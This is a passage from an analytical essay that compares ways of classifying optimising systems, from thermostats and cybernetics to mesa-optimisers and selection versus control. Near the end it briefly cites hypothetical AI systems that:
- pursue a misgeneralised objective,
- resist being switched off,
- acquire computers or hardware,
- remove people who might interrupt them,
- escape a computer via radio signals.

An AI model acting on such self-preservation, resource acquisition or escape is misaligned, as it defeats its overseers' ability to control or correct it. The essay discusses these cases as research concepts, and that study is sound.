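The scales may also conflict. Krakovna and Kumar suspect that a pattern can't easily be both robust and retargetable, because its surroundings might retarget it by accident. For example, a pattern that works as a general-purpose computer will compute something else if a stray glider changes its input. *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022) describes a similar conflict in engineering. A system is robust if many of its configurations do the same job, but a search through those configurations is then less likely to find a new job for it. The paper adds that flexibility at a lower level can make a system more robust at a higher one. For example, the valley robot gets the ball down reliably because it can change its route.

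A system cannot both absorb a disturbance and be retargeted by it, but it can absorb some disturbances and be retargeted by others. A robot could correct random errors in its memory and still accept a new destination from someone with the right password. A combined score would hide this difference, which is probably what the robot's owner most wants to know.

Duality differs from the other measures because more of it doesn't clearly mean more optimisation. If engineers made the vase robot able to repair itself, it would become more robust, and its engine would become harder to find by breaking parts. Duality seems more useful for describing how a system is organised than for ranking it. Dovetail goes further and lists robustness and retargetability among the measures that apply only when a system contains an optimiser. That seems too strict for robustness, since Flint's tree recovers from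 many kinds of damage without containing a separate optimiser.

### Thresholds

Anyone who wants to leave out the ball can set a minimum score. "Optimising systems that score at least 20 bits" is a sub-class, because it adds a condition to the broad definition, so it has the same problems as other ways of dividing the class. This threshold would admit the metal bar and exclude the robot with one vase.

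A threshold is most useful where something else changes at the same point. Boiling point is a good threshold, for example, because water behaves very differently above and below it. Nobody has found a similar change in optimising systems at 20 bits, or at any other score. Retargetability looks more promising because being able to give a system a new goal makes a practical difference to whoever controls it, but people would still have to agree on how small a "small change" must be.

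People who talk about "strong" optimisers often mean a particular kind of system. *A taxanomy of strong optimzers* starts from Flint's definition and describes agentic optimisers, which have reasons that motivate them, and scaffolded optimisers, which work through outside systems such as markets or the media. Neither description mentions a score. Even a weak agent would have reasons, and dividing a metal bar into more segments would not give it any.

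## Classifying systems by how they pursue a goal

People classified goal-seeking systems long before anyone tried to score them, and they often used the thermostat as an example. The device is old. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback machines, quotes a 1624 report that the inventor Cornelis Drebbel claimed to have made a furnace that would keep its fire at any desired heat.

Suppose a room cools by 0.1 °C an hour for every degree it is warmer than the air outside, and its heater adds 4 °C an hour. A thermostat turns the heater on when the room is below 20 °C and off when it is above. When it is 0 °C outside, a room at 20 °C loses 2 °C an hour, so the heater runs half the time. At −10 °C outside it runs three-quarters of the time, and at −20 °C it never stops. In colder weather the heater can't keep the room at 20 °C. When it is −30 °C outside, the room settles at 10 °C with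 the heater always on.

A room with no heater also settles at one temperature, the temperature outside. If it is 0 °C outside and someone warms the room to 20 °C, the room will cool to within a degree of zero in about 30 hours. Both rooms satisfy Flint's broad definition, since each returns to a target temperature from many others. But the thermostat's owner can change its target by turning the dial to 18 °C, which is an easy case of what Flint calls retargeting, while only the weather can change the unheated room's target. The thermostat also works by negative feedback, since its heater responds to the gap between the room's temperature and the dial setting.

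A movable target and negative feedback don't always go together, as two more rooms show. One has a heater that runs steadily at half power, with a knob to change the power. The other has a heater that uses a sensor on the outside wall to supply exactly the heat a room at 20 °C would lose in that weather. Suppose guests arrive and their body heat warms the room by 1 °C an hour.

| Heating | Settles at, when 0 °C outside | When −10 °C outside | When 0 °C outside, with guests |
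|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 °C | −10 °C | 10 °C |
| Fixed at half power | 20 °C | 10 °C | 30 °C |
| Outdoor sensor | 20 °C | 20 °C | 30 °C |
| Thermostat | 20 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C |

All four rooms are optimising systems, and the three heated ones have a target that somebody can change. Only the thermostat compensates for the guests, because it measures the room's temperature and so responds to anything that changes it, up to the limits of the heater. The outdoor sensor responds only to the one disturbance its designer thought of. So we learn something useful about a system when we classify it as an "optimising system with negative feedback".

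### Adding adjectives to "behaviour"

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, made negative feedback the centre of a general classification. They were a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer, and their paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. They started from a term even broader than "optimising system". They defined behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, admitted that this would be too broad to be useful by itself, and proposed to narrow it with adjectives:

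1. Behaviour is **active** if the thing itself is the source of the energy, and **passive** otherwise. A thrown stone is passive. So is a soaring bird, which steers by using energy that stays in the air.
2. Active behaviour is **purposeful** if we may interpret it as directed to a goal, and **purposeless** or random if we don't. A goal is a final condition in which the thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event.
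3. Purposeful behaviour has **feedback** if signals from the goal modify it while it is under way.
4. Feedback behaviour is **predictive** if it anticipates where the goal will be. An amoeba heads for the source of a stimulus, but a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going.

Predictions also differ in order. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction, because it predicts only the mouse's path. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target makes a second-order prediction, because they have to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. An archer needs a still higher order of prediction. An animal's senses also limit what it can predict. A bloodhound following a trail doesn't predict anything, because scent indicates only how far away something is.

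Rosenblueth and colleagues reject the view that all machines are purposeful. They count a torpedo that homes in on a ship as purposeful, but not a clock, because its hands aren't moving towards any final position. The broad definition excludes an idealised clock hand for nearly the same reason. Rosenblueth and colleagues also exclude the roulette wheel, which its makers design to have no purpose, and the gun, because somebody can fire it at random.

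They don't claim that this is the only way to classify behaviour. Each division picks out one feature that interests them and groups everything else together, however varied. They mention that one could just as well classify systems by whether their output is proportional to their input.

Their first division seems to exclude the ball in the valley, because its energy comes from whoever lifted it. But a clock's energy comes from whoever wound it, and they count the clock as active because a thing may store energy it received earlier. A ball left on a ledge last year and dislodged by the wind today has also been storing energy, so the line between the ball and the clock depends on how recent the input has to be.

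The third division is also not clear-cut. According to the paper, a snake strikes too fast for its nerves to carry new information about where the frog has gone, so the strike is purposeful but has no feedback. Yet the paper also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that "feedback" has two senses here: a signal from the goal has to start any purposeful action, but only some actions continue to respond to such signals. If the frog jumps during the strike, the snake misses. The strike by itself therefore doesn't satisfy the broad definition, although a snake that keeps trying until it has eaten might. So purposeful behaviour, as the 1943 paper defines it, overlaps with what optimising systems do but is not a sub-class of it.

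### Overshooting

The best evidence for the feedback class is a prediction that came out of it. While working on anti-aircraft guns, Wiener and Bigelow noticed that a machine with feedback can overshoot its target, overcorrect, and swing more and more widely. As Nahas recounts, they asked Rosenblueth whether any patients did the same. He replied that patients with purpose tremor did, and that doctors often linked the condition to injuries of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. These patients look normal at rest, but when one tries to drink from a glass of water, the hand swings further and further as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The 1943 paper therefore proposes that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback involved in deliberate movement.

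Suppose a machine that can both heat and cool checks a room once an hour and finds it 2 degrees too cold. If the machine changes the temperature by 1.5 times the gap each time, the room goes to 1 degree too warm, then half a degree too cold, and soon settles. If it changes the temperature by 2.5 times the gap, the room goes to 3 degrees too warm, then 4.5 degrees too cold, and the error keeps growing. The square-root program's error grows in the same way when it starts from 25.

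A ball also overshoots the bottom of its valley, but its swings can't grow unless something supplies energy, and friction always removes it. The unheated room never overshoots. So growing swings are a danger for systems that combine feedback with a source of power, and someone who knows only that a thing is an optimising system has no reason to look out for them. Knowing that a system belongs to this narrower group therefore allows the kind of inference that seemed to be missing from the class as a whole.

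### The argument with Taylor

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the 1943 criteria were far too broad. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, points out that a motionless object "behaves", by the 1943 definition, whenever the things around it move, since it then changes relative to its surroundings. He also complains that the 1943 paper never defines "correlation", which ordinarily means only that two things stand in some relation to each other, as any two things do.

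If any final condition can count as a goal, almost anything can count as purposeful. Nahas reports two of Taylor's examples: a roulette wheel with a weight added to it, and a clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Day.

Rosenblueth and Wiener correctly replied in the same year that a general concept need not be vague. "Whole number" is very general but precise, while "heap" is vague because nobody can say how many grains of sand make one. The broad definition of an optimising system is also more general than vague, although it uses the vague word "small" for the size of the target set. The reply is weaker as a defence of the original paper, because Rosenblueth and colleagues had called their own definition of purposeful behaviour "relatively vague". They had kept it because they found the concept useful.

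The reply also made the class larger. According to Nahas, Rosenblueth and Wiener now accepted that passive behaviour could be purposeful, and gave the compass and the weighted roulette wheel as examples. Once they counted the compass as purposeful, they would struggle to exclude the ball. They also insisted that we must be able to recognise a purpose from the act, without studying or guessing at the structure of whatever performs it. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes an example from the reply, in which a car follows a man down the road in order to run him over. Rosenblueth and Wiener ask what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if the car had its own sensors and controls instead of a human driver.

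It makes little difference to the man unless he tries to plead with the driver. But the rule about recognising purposes from acts is harder to follow than the example suggests. The room with the outdoor sensor and the room with the thermostat behave identically in any weather that the heaters can cope with. To tell them apart from their behaviour, an observer has to think of warming the rooms from inside, for example by inviting guests, because only the thermostat would respond by turning down the heat.

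The broad definition deals with Taylor's two examples better than the 1943 criteria do, because it asks what would happen after a disturbance. If the weight makes the wheel stop at one number, the wheel will turn back to that number after a gentle push, so it qualifies. Someone who had put the clock back three hours earlier in the day would have found it stopped at nine, so the clock was never tending towards midnight. (If a peg had jammed the hands at twelve, it would have stopped there wherever they started, and would qualify.)

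In a rejoinder, Taylor granted that the reply had cleared up some of the difficulties, and accepted the criticism that he had not offered an account of his own. He then gave one based on beliefs and desires, both broadly understood. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor still held that nobody can identify the goal of a machine's behaviour without implicitly bringing in human purposes.

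Taylor has a point that the goal we name can depend on more than the system's behaviour, though he hasn't shown that the choice is unlimited. We can find a thermostat's set point by warming and cooling the room and watching when the heater comes on. Suppose the set point is 20 °C, and someone puts a lamp next to the thermostat so that the sensor is always 5 degrees warmer than the room. The room now settles at 15 °C and the sensor at 20 °C. From the behaviour alone, the most natural conclusion is that the system regulates the temperature of its sensor, and did so all along. If we say instead that its goal is a room at 20 °C and that the lamp has interfered with it, we are relying on what we know about why people buy thermostats. The choice still has limits, since nobody could reasonably conclude from these tests that the system regulates humidity.

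Another difficulty is that someone can search for an object that doesn't exist. In 1917 the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry reviewed a thesis that Taylor considered virtually identical to Rosenblueth and Wiener's, but Perry doubted that it described real purpose. A year later he considered someone who searches a house for a pin when there isn't one. The 1943 definition doesn't cover this case because it requires another object, and there is no pin to send a signal. The broad definition doesn't cover it either. If "holding a pin" is the target set, nobody in that house can reach it from any starting state, so there is no basin of attraction. To solve this, Perry compared the search to a lock, and finding the pin to a key that would fit the lock if the key existed. As Nahas observes, this means inferring the goal from something inside the searcher, which Rosenblueth and Wiener wanted to avoid.

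### What counts as feedback

Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, points out that both critics and supporters of the 1943 paper accepted the concept of feedback largely on intuition. The critics attacked the paper's use of the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour with feedback, and its rule against looking inside a system.

The unheated room shows why intuition isn't enough. It loses heat in proportion to the gap between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, so there too a gap drives a change that shrinks the gap. Taylor restates negative feedback as the effects of a thing's behaviour acting back on it indirectly and opposing what it is doing. As a warm room loses heat, it cools, which slows further heat loss. Unless "indirectly" rules this out, the unheated room has negative feedback, and so does almost everything else that settles into a stable state.

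Later definitions have the same problem. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* describes the goals of control systems as states they try to achieve and maintain despite obstacles or perturbations. Without "try to", this is nearly the same as the broad definition, and a ball in a valley meets it.

### Boulding's levels

Boulding offers a better way to distinguish the two rooms. He arranges systems in nine levels of increasing complexity and puts thermostats one level above systems that merely settle into equilibrium.

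| Level | Example | What is new at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Frameworks | The arrangement of atoms in a crystal | A fixed structure |
| 2. Clockworks | The solar system, a steam engine | Movement that follows necessarily from the system's laws |
| 3. Thermostats | A heating system | Information about the gap between the actual and the desired state |
| 4. Cells | A single-celled organism | Self-maintenance, while material flows through |
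| 5. Plants | A tree | Cells that divide the work, and growth to a blueprint |
| 6. Animals | A cat | Specialised senses, and an inner picture of the surroundings |
| 7. Humans | A person | Self-consciousness and language |
| 8. Social organisations | A firm | Roles linked by communication |
| 9. Transcendental systems | Whatever is beyond our knowledge | Not specified |

In a thermostat, he says, the transmission and interpretation of information is an essential part of the system. A lamp can mislead a thermostat because the sensor's reading may differ from the temperature of the room, whereas nothing in the unheated room takes a reading. He adds that the equilibrium can be set at different values, and that the difference between the recorded value and the ideal one drives the system. The heated rooms show that these three conditions differ and that only the last picks out the thermostat.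 The room with the fixed heater has a movable equilibrium but uses no information. The room with the outdoor sensor uses information and has a movable equilibrium, but its heater doesn't respond to the difference between the room's temperature and the ideal.

Boulding puts simple equilibrium systems, such as a ball at rest in a valley, on the same level as clocks, because we can't tell whether an equilibrium is stable without knowing how the system would move if displaced. This is sensible for a theorist, who would use the same kind of equations for both. But the broad definition includes the ball and excludes the idealised clock hand, so it covers only part of his second level. His levels are therefore not sub-classes of optimising systems, though the ones above the second come close.

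Each level, in a sense, includes those below it. A person regulates body temperature much as a thermostat regulates a room's temperature, and a person who falls off a ladder moves like any other falling object. So people who ask what level a thing belongs to usually mean the highest one, though a lower one may be enough to answer a particular question.

The abilities may not arrive in the fixed order that the ladder implies. Boulding suspected that reproduction might be more basic than self-maintenance, since a virus may be able to reproduce without maintaining itself as a cell does. He also found it almost inconceivable that anyone could make a machine that writes poems. Language models now do this, which is one of the abilities he gives to humans at the seventh level. But they don't grow, take in food or repair themselves, so they lack the self-maintenance he expects from the fourth level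 upwards.

### Ackoff's six types

Ackoff (1971), in *Towards a System of Systems Concepts*, classifies systems by whether their behaviour is determined or chosen, and whether their outcome is fixed, determined or chosen. The classification doesn't refer to plants, animals or any other natural kind. Ackoff was writing for management researchers and wanted a consistent set of terms that would apply to machines, people and organisations.

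| Type | Behaviour | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-maintaining | Varies, but determined | Fixed | A heating system with a thermostat |
| Goal-seeking | Varies, and chosen | Fixed | An electronic rat that solves mazes |
| Multi-goal-seeking | Varies, and chosen | Varies, but determined | A computer that plays whichever of two games it is told to |
| Purposive | Varies, and chosen | Varies, but determined, and the goals have something in common | The same computer, since both goals are to win |
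| Purposeful | Varies, and chosen | Varies, and chosen | A person |
| Ideal-seeking | Varies, and chosen | Varies, and chosen in pursuit of an ideal | Scientists who want to eliminate errors of observation |

Ackoff says a system *reacts* when an event is enough to determine its behaviour, as a light does when somebody flips the switch. A person who turns on the light because it is getting dark is *responding*, since the darkness prompted the action but wasn't sufficient for it. State-maintaining systems only react, while goal-seeking ones respond.

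Defining the last two types requires three more terms. A purposeful system's *goal* is an outcome it prefers and can obtain within a given period. Its *objective* is a preferred outcome it can't obtain in that period but can obtain later. For a pupil whose goal this year is to pass, graduation may be an objective. An *ideal* can never be obtained, but it can be approached without limit. The traveller discussed earlier, who always wants to go faster and so has no set target, is pursuing an ideal. But a rocket that kept accelerating would not be ideal-seeking, because it couldn't choose to do anything else.

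Many household thermostats keep a room at 20 °C by day and 16 °C by night, and no type in the table clearly fits them. Such a thermostat isn't state-maintaining over a whole day because the outcome varies, and it isn't multi-goal-seeking because its behaviour is determined. We could treat it as one state-maintaining system by day and another by night, or include the clock in its state and describe its target as a daily cycle. Either would work, but the thermostat's type then depends on how we describe it.

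Ackoff also divides adaptation into four kinds, according to whether a change comes from the system or its environment, and which of the two the system alters in response. Someone in a room that has become too hot can turn on the air conditioning or move to a cooler room. Someone who has chills from a cold can turn up the heating or take medicine. This distinction needs only a boundary between the system and its environment. Ackoff accepts that a thermostat responding to cold weather is altering its environment if we leave the room out of the system, and altering itself if we include the room.

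### The same cases in each scheme

An asterisk in the table below marks a case that the scheme's authors didn't place themselves, where the entry follows from their definitions.

| System | Rosenblueth and colleagues | Boulding | Ackoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Active, purposeless | Clockwork | None of the six* |
| Unheated room | Passive* | Clockwork* | State-maintaining* |
| Ball in a valley | Passive* | Clockwork* | State-maintaining* |
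| Compass | Passive, purposeful (from 1950) | Clockwork* | Static, and also state-maintaining |
| Room with a thermostat | Feedback, not predictive* | Thermostat | State-maintaining |
| Electronic rat in a maze | Purposeful, no feedback* | Thermostat, roughly* | Goal-seeking |
| Tree | Feedback, not predictive* | Plant | Purposeful* |
| Cat chasing a mouse | Feedback, first-order prediction | Animal | Purposeful* |
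| Person | Feedback, higher-order prediction | Human | Purposeful |
| Firm | Feedback, predictive* | Social organisation | Purposeful |

The ball and the thermostat are far apart in the 1943 scheme and one level apart in Boulding's, but both belong to the lowest of Ackoff's types, the state-maintaining system. Such a system has to react in only one way to any one event, react differently to different events, and end up in the same state each time. A ball meets all three conditions, since it rolls back to the right when pushed to the left, rolls back to the left when pushed to the right, and ends at the bottom either way. Ackoff also requires the system to discriminate between the states it reacts to. This doesn't seem to exclude the ball, because he includes the compass, and a compass needle discriminates between east and west no better than a ball discriminates between left and right. His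 lowest type therefore includes much the same systems as the broad definition, and anyone who wants to separate thermostats from balls needs one of the other schemes.

Ackoff first gives the compass as an example of a static system, one to which no events occur, because it virtually always points to the magnetic north pole. A few pages later he calls it state-maintaining, because it points there in many different environments. These classifications conflict less than they seem to, since the needle's direction hardly changes relative to the pole but changes relative to the case whenever somebody turns the case. Ackoff says that the same object can be static under one description and dynamic under another. A building, for example, is static for most of us but dynamic for an engineer who studies how it bends. He also calls a system *homeostatic* if it keeps its state constant by making internal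 adjustments. Still, a reader can't tell what kind of system a compass is without knowing which description he has in mind.

The electronic rat fits the 1943 scheme badly. It changes direction when it runs into a wall, but its signals come from the walls, and it gets none from the exit until it arrives there. Read strictly, the definition implies that the rat has no feedback. This puts it in the same class as the striking snake, which can't correct its strike, even though the rat does almost nothing except correct its course.

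The tree is an awkward case for Ackoff. He says organisms are purposeful systems and makes no exception for plants, so on his account a tree must choose its own ends. The 1943 scheme is more plausible here, since a shoot bending towards the light behaves much like the amoeba.

### Choice without a chooser

Nearly all the differences between Ackoff's types depend on the word "chosen", and his examples suggest that a system can do very little and still count as choosing. In one example, an electronic rat turns right when it hits a wall. If it is blocked again, it goes in the opposite direction, and if it is blocked a third time, it goes back the way it came. Ackoff counts this as choosing because the rat responds differently to the same kind of event in an unchanging maze.

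But the rat must have some record of how many times it has been stopped. If we include this count in its state, each combination of a count and a wall leads to exactly one turn, and the rat is only reacting. Whether the rat chooses therefore depends on whether our description of it includes the count.

Ackoff could answer that choosing just means letting an internal record affect the response. In that case, most thermostats choose. To avoid switching the heater on and off every few seconds, they typically turn it on at, say, 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C. At 20 °C, the heater may be on or off, depending on what it was doing before.

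He also describes how to build a goal-seeking system out of two state-maintaining devices. One closes the windows when the room gets cold. The other waits a short time and lights the furnace if the room is still cold. Together they count as goal-seeking because they have two ways of warming the room and use the second if the first fails, even though each device only reacts and the only thing added is a delay.

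A purposeful system, which by Ackoff's definition selects its own ends and "displays will", can be built from two goal-seeking devices that pursue opposite goals in each of two environments, plus a controller that uses random numbers to decide which device to switch on. For example, one device might warm a house to 20 °C on weekdays and 16 °C at weekends, while the other does the reverse. Every morning a computer generates a random number and turns on one of them. The house can then pursue either temperature on any day, and can reach it in more than one way, so it meets the definition.

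The house even has preferences under Ackoff's definition, in which the relative value of an outcome for a purposeful system is the probability that the system will produce it when every outcome is available with certainty. If the computer picks the device set to 20 °C on seven mornings out of ten, then 20 °C has a value of 0.7 for the house and 16 °C a value of 0.3. Few people would accept that the house wants to be warm, or that it has a will of its own. Someone who adjusted the random numbers would change these values, but nothing in the house would resist or detect the change.

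We could define "chosen" by what an observer can predict. A response would then be anything the observer can forecast only as a probability, given the event that prompted it. This definition is clear enough to use, and may be all a manager needs when dealing with a supplier. But a thermostat with a loose wire would also count as responding, since the heater would sometimes come on in the cold and sometimes not, and it would no longer count once the wire was repaired. To separate the person from the faulty thermostat, a definition would have to mention something that happens before the system acts, such as comparing the outcomes of different actions. Ackoff's definitions of his types mention only events, behaviour and outcomes.

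## Classifying systems by search, planning and learning

Several AI researchers have tried to define optimisation by what happens inside a system rather than by where the system ends up. One such internal difference is whether the system compares options before acting. A chess program does this by working out possible sequences of moves and replies and scoring the resulting positions, whereas a thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold, whatever will happen next.

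Programs that solve equations are a harder test for these proposals. A program can solve 2x + y = 5 and x + 3y = 10 by elimination. It subtracts half of the first equation from the second, which leaves 2.5y = 7.5, so y is 3 and x is 1. The program has also solved an optimisation problem, because these values minimise the function x² + xy + 1.5y² − 5x − 10y. The function is smallest where both of its slopes, in x and in y, are zero, and setting them to zero gives the same two equations.

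### Search under an explicit objective

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. They wanted to know when training a neural network produces a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained network that is itself an optimiser. The training procedure is an optimiser because it searches for good weights, but the resulting network may not be. For example, a network that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best one is an optimiser, while an image classifier usually isn't.

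Such a network may have picked up the wrong objective. In one of the paper's examples, a program learns to reach the doors in a maze where all the doors are red. In a new maze with blue doors, it might skilfully find its way to red objects that aren't doors.

By this definition a bottle cap is not an optimiser, because it runs no algorithm. Its designer did the searching. A thermostat has a stored target but doesn't search, so it isn't an optimiser either. The chess program is one, but the elimination program is not, since it considers no candidates and each of its steps follows from the one before.

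Some cases are less clear. Noughts and crosses has only a few thousand positions, so one program could search through every continuation while another looked up its moves in a table generated by the first. The two would play identically, but only the one that searches would be an optimiser. That distinction may be right for predicting what a program would do under new rules, but it makes no difference to an opponent.

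It is also unclear what counts as an explicit objective. Flint's square-root program calculates (x² − 2)² at every step but updates x using only its slope, so deleting that calculation would not change the path x takes. If the objective is explicit only when the program includes the calculation, the definition depends on code that doesn't affect x. If the formula for the slope is enough, it is hard to say why a thermostat's wiring doesn't also count as an explicit objective.

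Hubinger and colleagues worry about systems that push the world towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They admit in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for this behaviour. They assume that search and the behaviour go together, and say that someone should check this assumption.

The reader who asked Flint about the traveller with no top speed similarly suggested defining optimisation by computation rather than by outcomes. As a first attempt, the reader proposed that an agent is an optimiser if it uses abstraction to plan towards a goal. The reader's argument was that flicking an off switch is a tiny disturbance, yet it turns a powerful AI system into one that does nothing. The reader thought that to measure disturbances in a way that makes sense of this, we already need to know which part of the system is doing the optimising, and Flint's definition leaves that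 out.

The drawback of this definition is that it excludes natural selection, which doesn't plan. The reader noticed this and thought the definition would need broadening, but preferred a vague definition that was right to a precise one that was wrong. One could broaden it to include anything that tries out variants and keeps the better ones, which is roughly what Abram Demski calls selection.

### Selection and control

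Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* (2019) partly in reply to Hubinger and colleagues, who he thought had covered only half of the subject. A *selection* process can generate any candidate, evaluate it, and try again. Earlier attempts don't affect how good later ones are, and only the final output matters. A *control* process has only one run. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile. It can't fly ten routes and keep the best, and each turn limits where it can go next. *Control vs Selection*, a later essay that applies the distinction to civilisation, describes the contrasting case of finding the target with a device that can teleport you to any point in space and back.

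The difference affects how we measure optimisation. If a program tests 1,000 designs and outputs the best, Yudkowsky's formula gives it about 10 bits, and anyone can check that score against the list of designs. A thermostat produces only one history of the room's temperature. To score it, we have to decide what else might have happened, and the score depends on whether we imagine the heater always off, always on or switching at random.

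A chess program both searches and controls. It is a controller because it can't take back a move in a real game, but before each move it searches by trying out many moves in its model of the game. Demski says that putting a search inside a controller is the best way we know to make a powerful controller. We can judge the program by how well it chooses within its model or by how well it does in the real game, and the two judgements can differ. If a bug made the program treat knights as unable to jump, it could search its model perfectly and still lose.

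Control can also occur inside selection. An engineer who tests wing shapes in a wind tunnel is selecting, but each test costs money, so choosing what to test next is a control problem.

Demski thinks that things can be "agent-like" without searching. A guided missile could use a simple model to predict where its target is going and calculate its course from a formula. It would have an objective and a model of the world, but Hubinger and colleagues would not count it as an optimiser. Plants have no obvious stored target, yet Demski compares them to very complex thermostats. He suggests that somebody could invent a measure of control that gave thermostats a high score and bottle caps a very low one. Such a measure would help with the ball in the valley, which, like a bottle cap, has no sensors, but he doesn't say how to construct it.

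Demski also fails to find an exact line between selection and control. Perfect feedback on each candidate can't be what defines selection, because a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. Having choices that don't affect each other doesn't define it either. When a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds, pulling one lever doesn't change the odds on the other machines, but every pull costs money, so Demski counts this as control. The best criterion he finds is that only the end result matters in selection, while every step along the way matters in control. But natural selection has no end result, and he is sure it is selection. He finally wonders whether the words describe two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

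The elimination program shows how loose the categories are. It isn't selecting, because it tests no candidates. Demski says that if testing required infinite resources, a search would become pure control, because it would have to use whatever information it had about the objective, perhaps the objective's source code, to produce one correct answer. Elimination fits that description, so it counts as control, like the thermostat, even though it gets no feedback.

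### Solving a problem and changing the world

Joar Skalse, who wrote the 2019 paper with Hubinger, separates two meanings of the word in *Two senses of “optimizer”*. A system may be an optimiser because it solves an optimisation problem, or because it pushes its surroundings in a certain direction. A program that finds the most profitable mix of products for a factory solves a problem, but if we connected its output to a robot's motors, there is no reason to expect the robot to achieve anything. Skalse's opposite example is a simple learning program that keeps a table of how well each action has turned out in each situation. It comes to steer its environment, but Skalse says that it runs no optimisation algorithm. (Picking the best entry in the table is arguably a very small search.)

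A thermostat changes its surroundings but doesn't solve an optimisation problem, while a chess program does both, if we count the game as its surroundings. The elimination program only solves problems. One commenter doubted that a solver of linear equations is an optimiser even in the problem-solving sense, because solving equations doesn't imply a goal. The same program could be used to find where two straight roads cross. It seems to optimise only when its equations come from a function that somebody wants to minimise.

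Skalse thinks that arguments about AI risk sometimes shift from one meaning to the other. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines software that plans how to search for a solution. Its plan begins with acquiring more computers and getting rid of people who might interrupt it. Skalse sees no reason why a better problem-solver would start to steer the world.

Some commenters replied that there is no sharp boundary between a computer and the world, because memory is physical and every solver therefore changes its surroundings when it changes its own memory. Skalse had anticipated this objection, and compares a computer that solves huge problems very quickly with one that solves problems and also tries to stop people turning it off. The two are clearly different, and the harmless one might be the better solver. The broad definition of an optimising system can also express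 this difference, since only the second computer keeps going when someone tries to turn it off.

A better objection is that a solver could start to steer by accident. One commenter imagined a program that searches for whichever program would produce an answer soonest. It might find one that makes the computer's circuits emit radio signals, gets onto the internet through a nearby router, and orders faster hardware. The commenter suggested ranking the candidates by a calculated estimate of their running time instead of by how soon the answer actually arrives. Whether a solver steers therefore depends more on where its feedback comes from than on how strong it is.

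How a system is connected to the world also affects how we classify it. Another commenter pointed out that if we wrote the workings of the world into a logic problem and asked a powerful enough solver for actions that achieve some goal, the solver would look like an optimiser of the world, at least once something carried out the actions. The solver's internals would be unchanged, so steering the world seems to be a property of the whole arrangement, as Flint says optimisation is.

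### A solver that finishes in one step

John Wentworth's biggest objection to Flint's definition is that it requires time. A system has to start outside the target set and move into it, but the statement of an optimisation problem doesn't involve time. Wentworth's example is a program like the one that finds √2 by algebra, but for any convex (bowl-shaped) function. Elimination likewise solves the two equations above by algebra.

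If someone changes the 7.5 to 10 halfway through, the program finds that y is 4 and x is 0.5, and nothing corrects the error. Another program might guess y, use the first equation to find x, use the second to find a new y, and repeat. If it starts with y at 0, it gets 2.5, then 2.92, then 2.99. Each round cuts the error in y to a sixth, so if someone overwrites y with 100, the program gets back to within 0.1 of the right answer in four rounds. As with the two programs for √2, only the one that repeats its steps clearly fits the broad definition.

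Flint replied that one-step methods are rare in practice. He said elimination is so unstable that people usually solve linear equations with the singular value decomposition, which computers find by repeated approximation. He was wrong about this, since widely used software, including Python's NumPy library, solves ordinary sets of linear equations by a form of elimination. His claim holds better for polynomial equations, which are usually solved by iteration. Even the formula for quadratics needs a square root, which computers typically find by iteration.

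He also said that the later steps of a singular value decomposition drive the error from a flipped bit back to zero, but that isn't generally true either. The usual methods repeatedly transform a working copy of the original table of numbers, so an error in the copy leaves the program solving a different problem. Repeated steps correct such an error only if each one refers back to the original problem, as in the square-root program.

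In his main answer, Flint agreed that people call one-step methods optimisation and that his definition doesn't match this usage. He is interested in processes that keep driving the world towards a target when something disturbs them, because he thinks they are central to AI. He allowed that "optimising system" might not be quite the right name for them. A commenter suggested keeping "maximise" for finding the highest value and "optimise" for improving step by step, which would settle the vocabulary if people adopted it.

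Another reader argued that the one-step solver fits the definition. Its answer register can contain any number at the start but contains the right one at the end, so a large set of states leads to a small one. Wentworth objected that this is true of any program with a fixed output. The reader accepted that, but Wentworth still thought the solver was an optimiser in a much stronger sense than a random program.

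On this reading, we also ignore disturbances that come after the answer appears. If the elimination program ran in a loop, solving the stored equations again every second and replacing any wrong answer, it would correct for those too. It would then plainly qualify as an optimising system, as would the program that keeps resetting a register to zero. For software, meeting the broad definition depends on whether a program repeats its work, and hardly at all on whether it finds anything good.

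So the definition admits a ball and leaves out something that most people would call an optimiser. Defining a sub-class can't fix the omission, because adding a condition to a class can't bring in anything from outside it. Not all systems that search internally form a sub-class, either. Wentworth mentions a program that tests many options at the same time and selects the best. It searches under an explicit objective, but if it searches only once, it won't correct its answer after someone overwrites it, so it falls outside the definition.

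Wentworth also saw a practical danger if an AI system uses iteration for small problems and combines the results in a single step. Even if we made sure that the small solvers aimed at the right things, we might still know little about what the whole system aims at.

### A reason that generalises

The critic who complained that Flint's definition covers leaves and toasters offered a replacement in 2021. Informally, the critic defines an optimiser as something that can do well on some objective "for a reason that generalizes". More exactly, a system is an optimiser if, for a very wide variety of other objectives, a short, concrete change to it would produce a system that scores unusually well on that objective. The description of the change has to be much shorter than a description of the new system from scratch. Humans qualify, because we need only describe a change in what they want. A toaster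 doesn't, because very little of what makes it good at toasting bread would help with anything else. The word "concrete" rules out descriptions like "this rock, but excellent at optimising".

The critic at first required the original system to score well too, but dropped this requirement because people can fail badly at what they are trying to do. For example, someone might start a war to improve matters and make them much worse.

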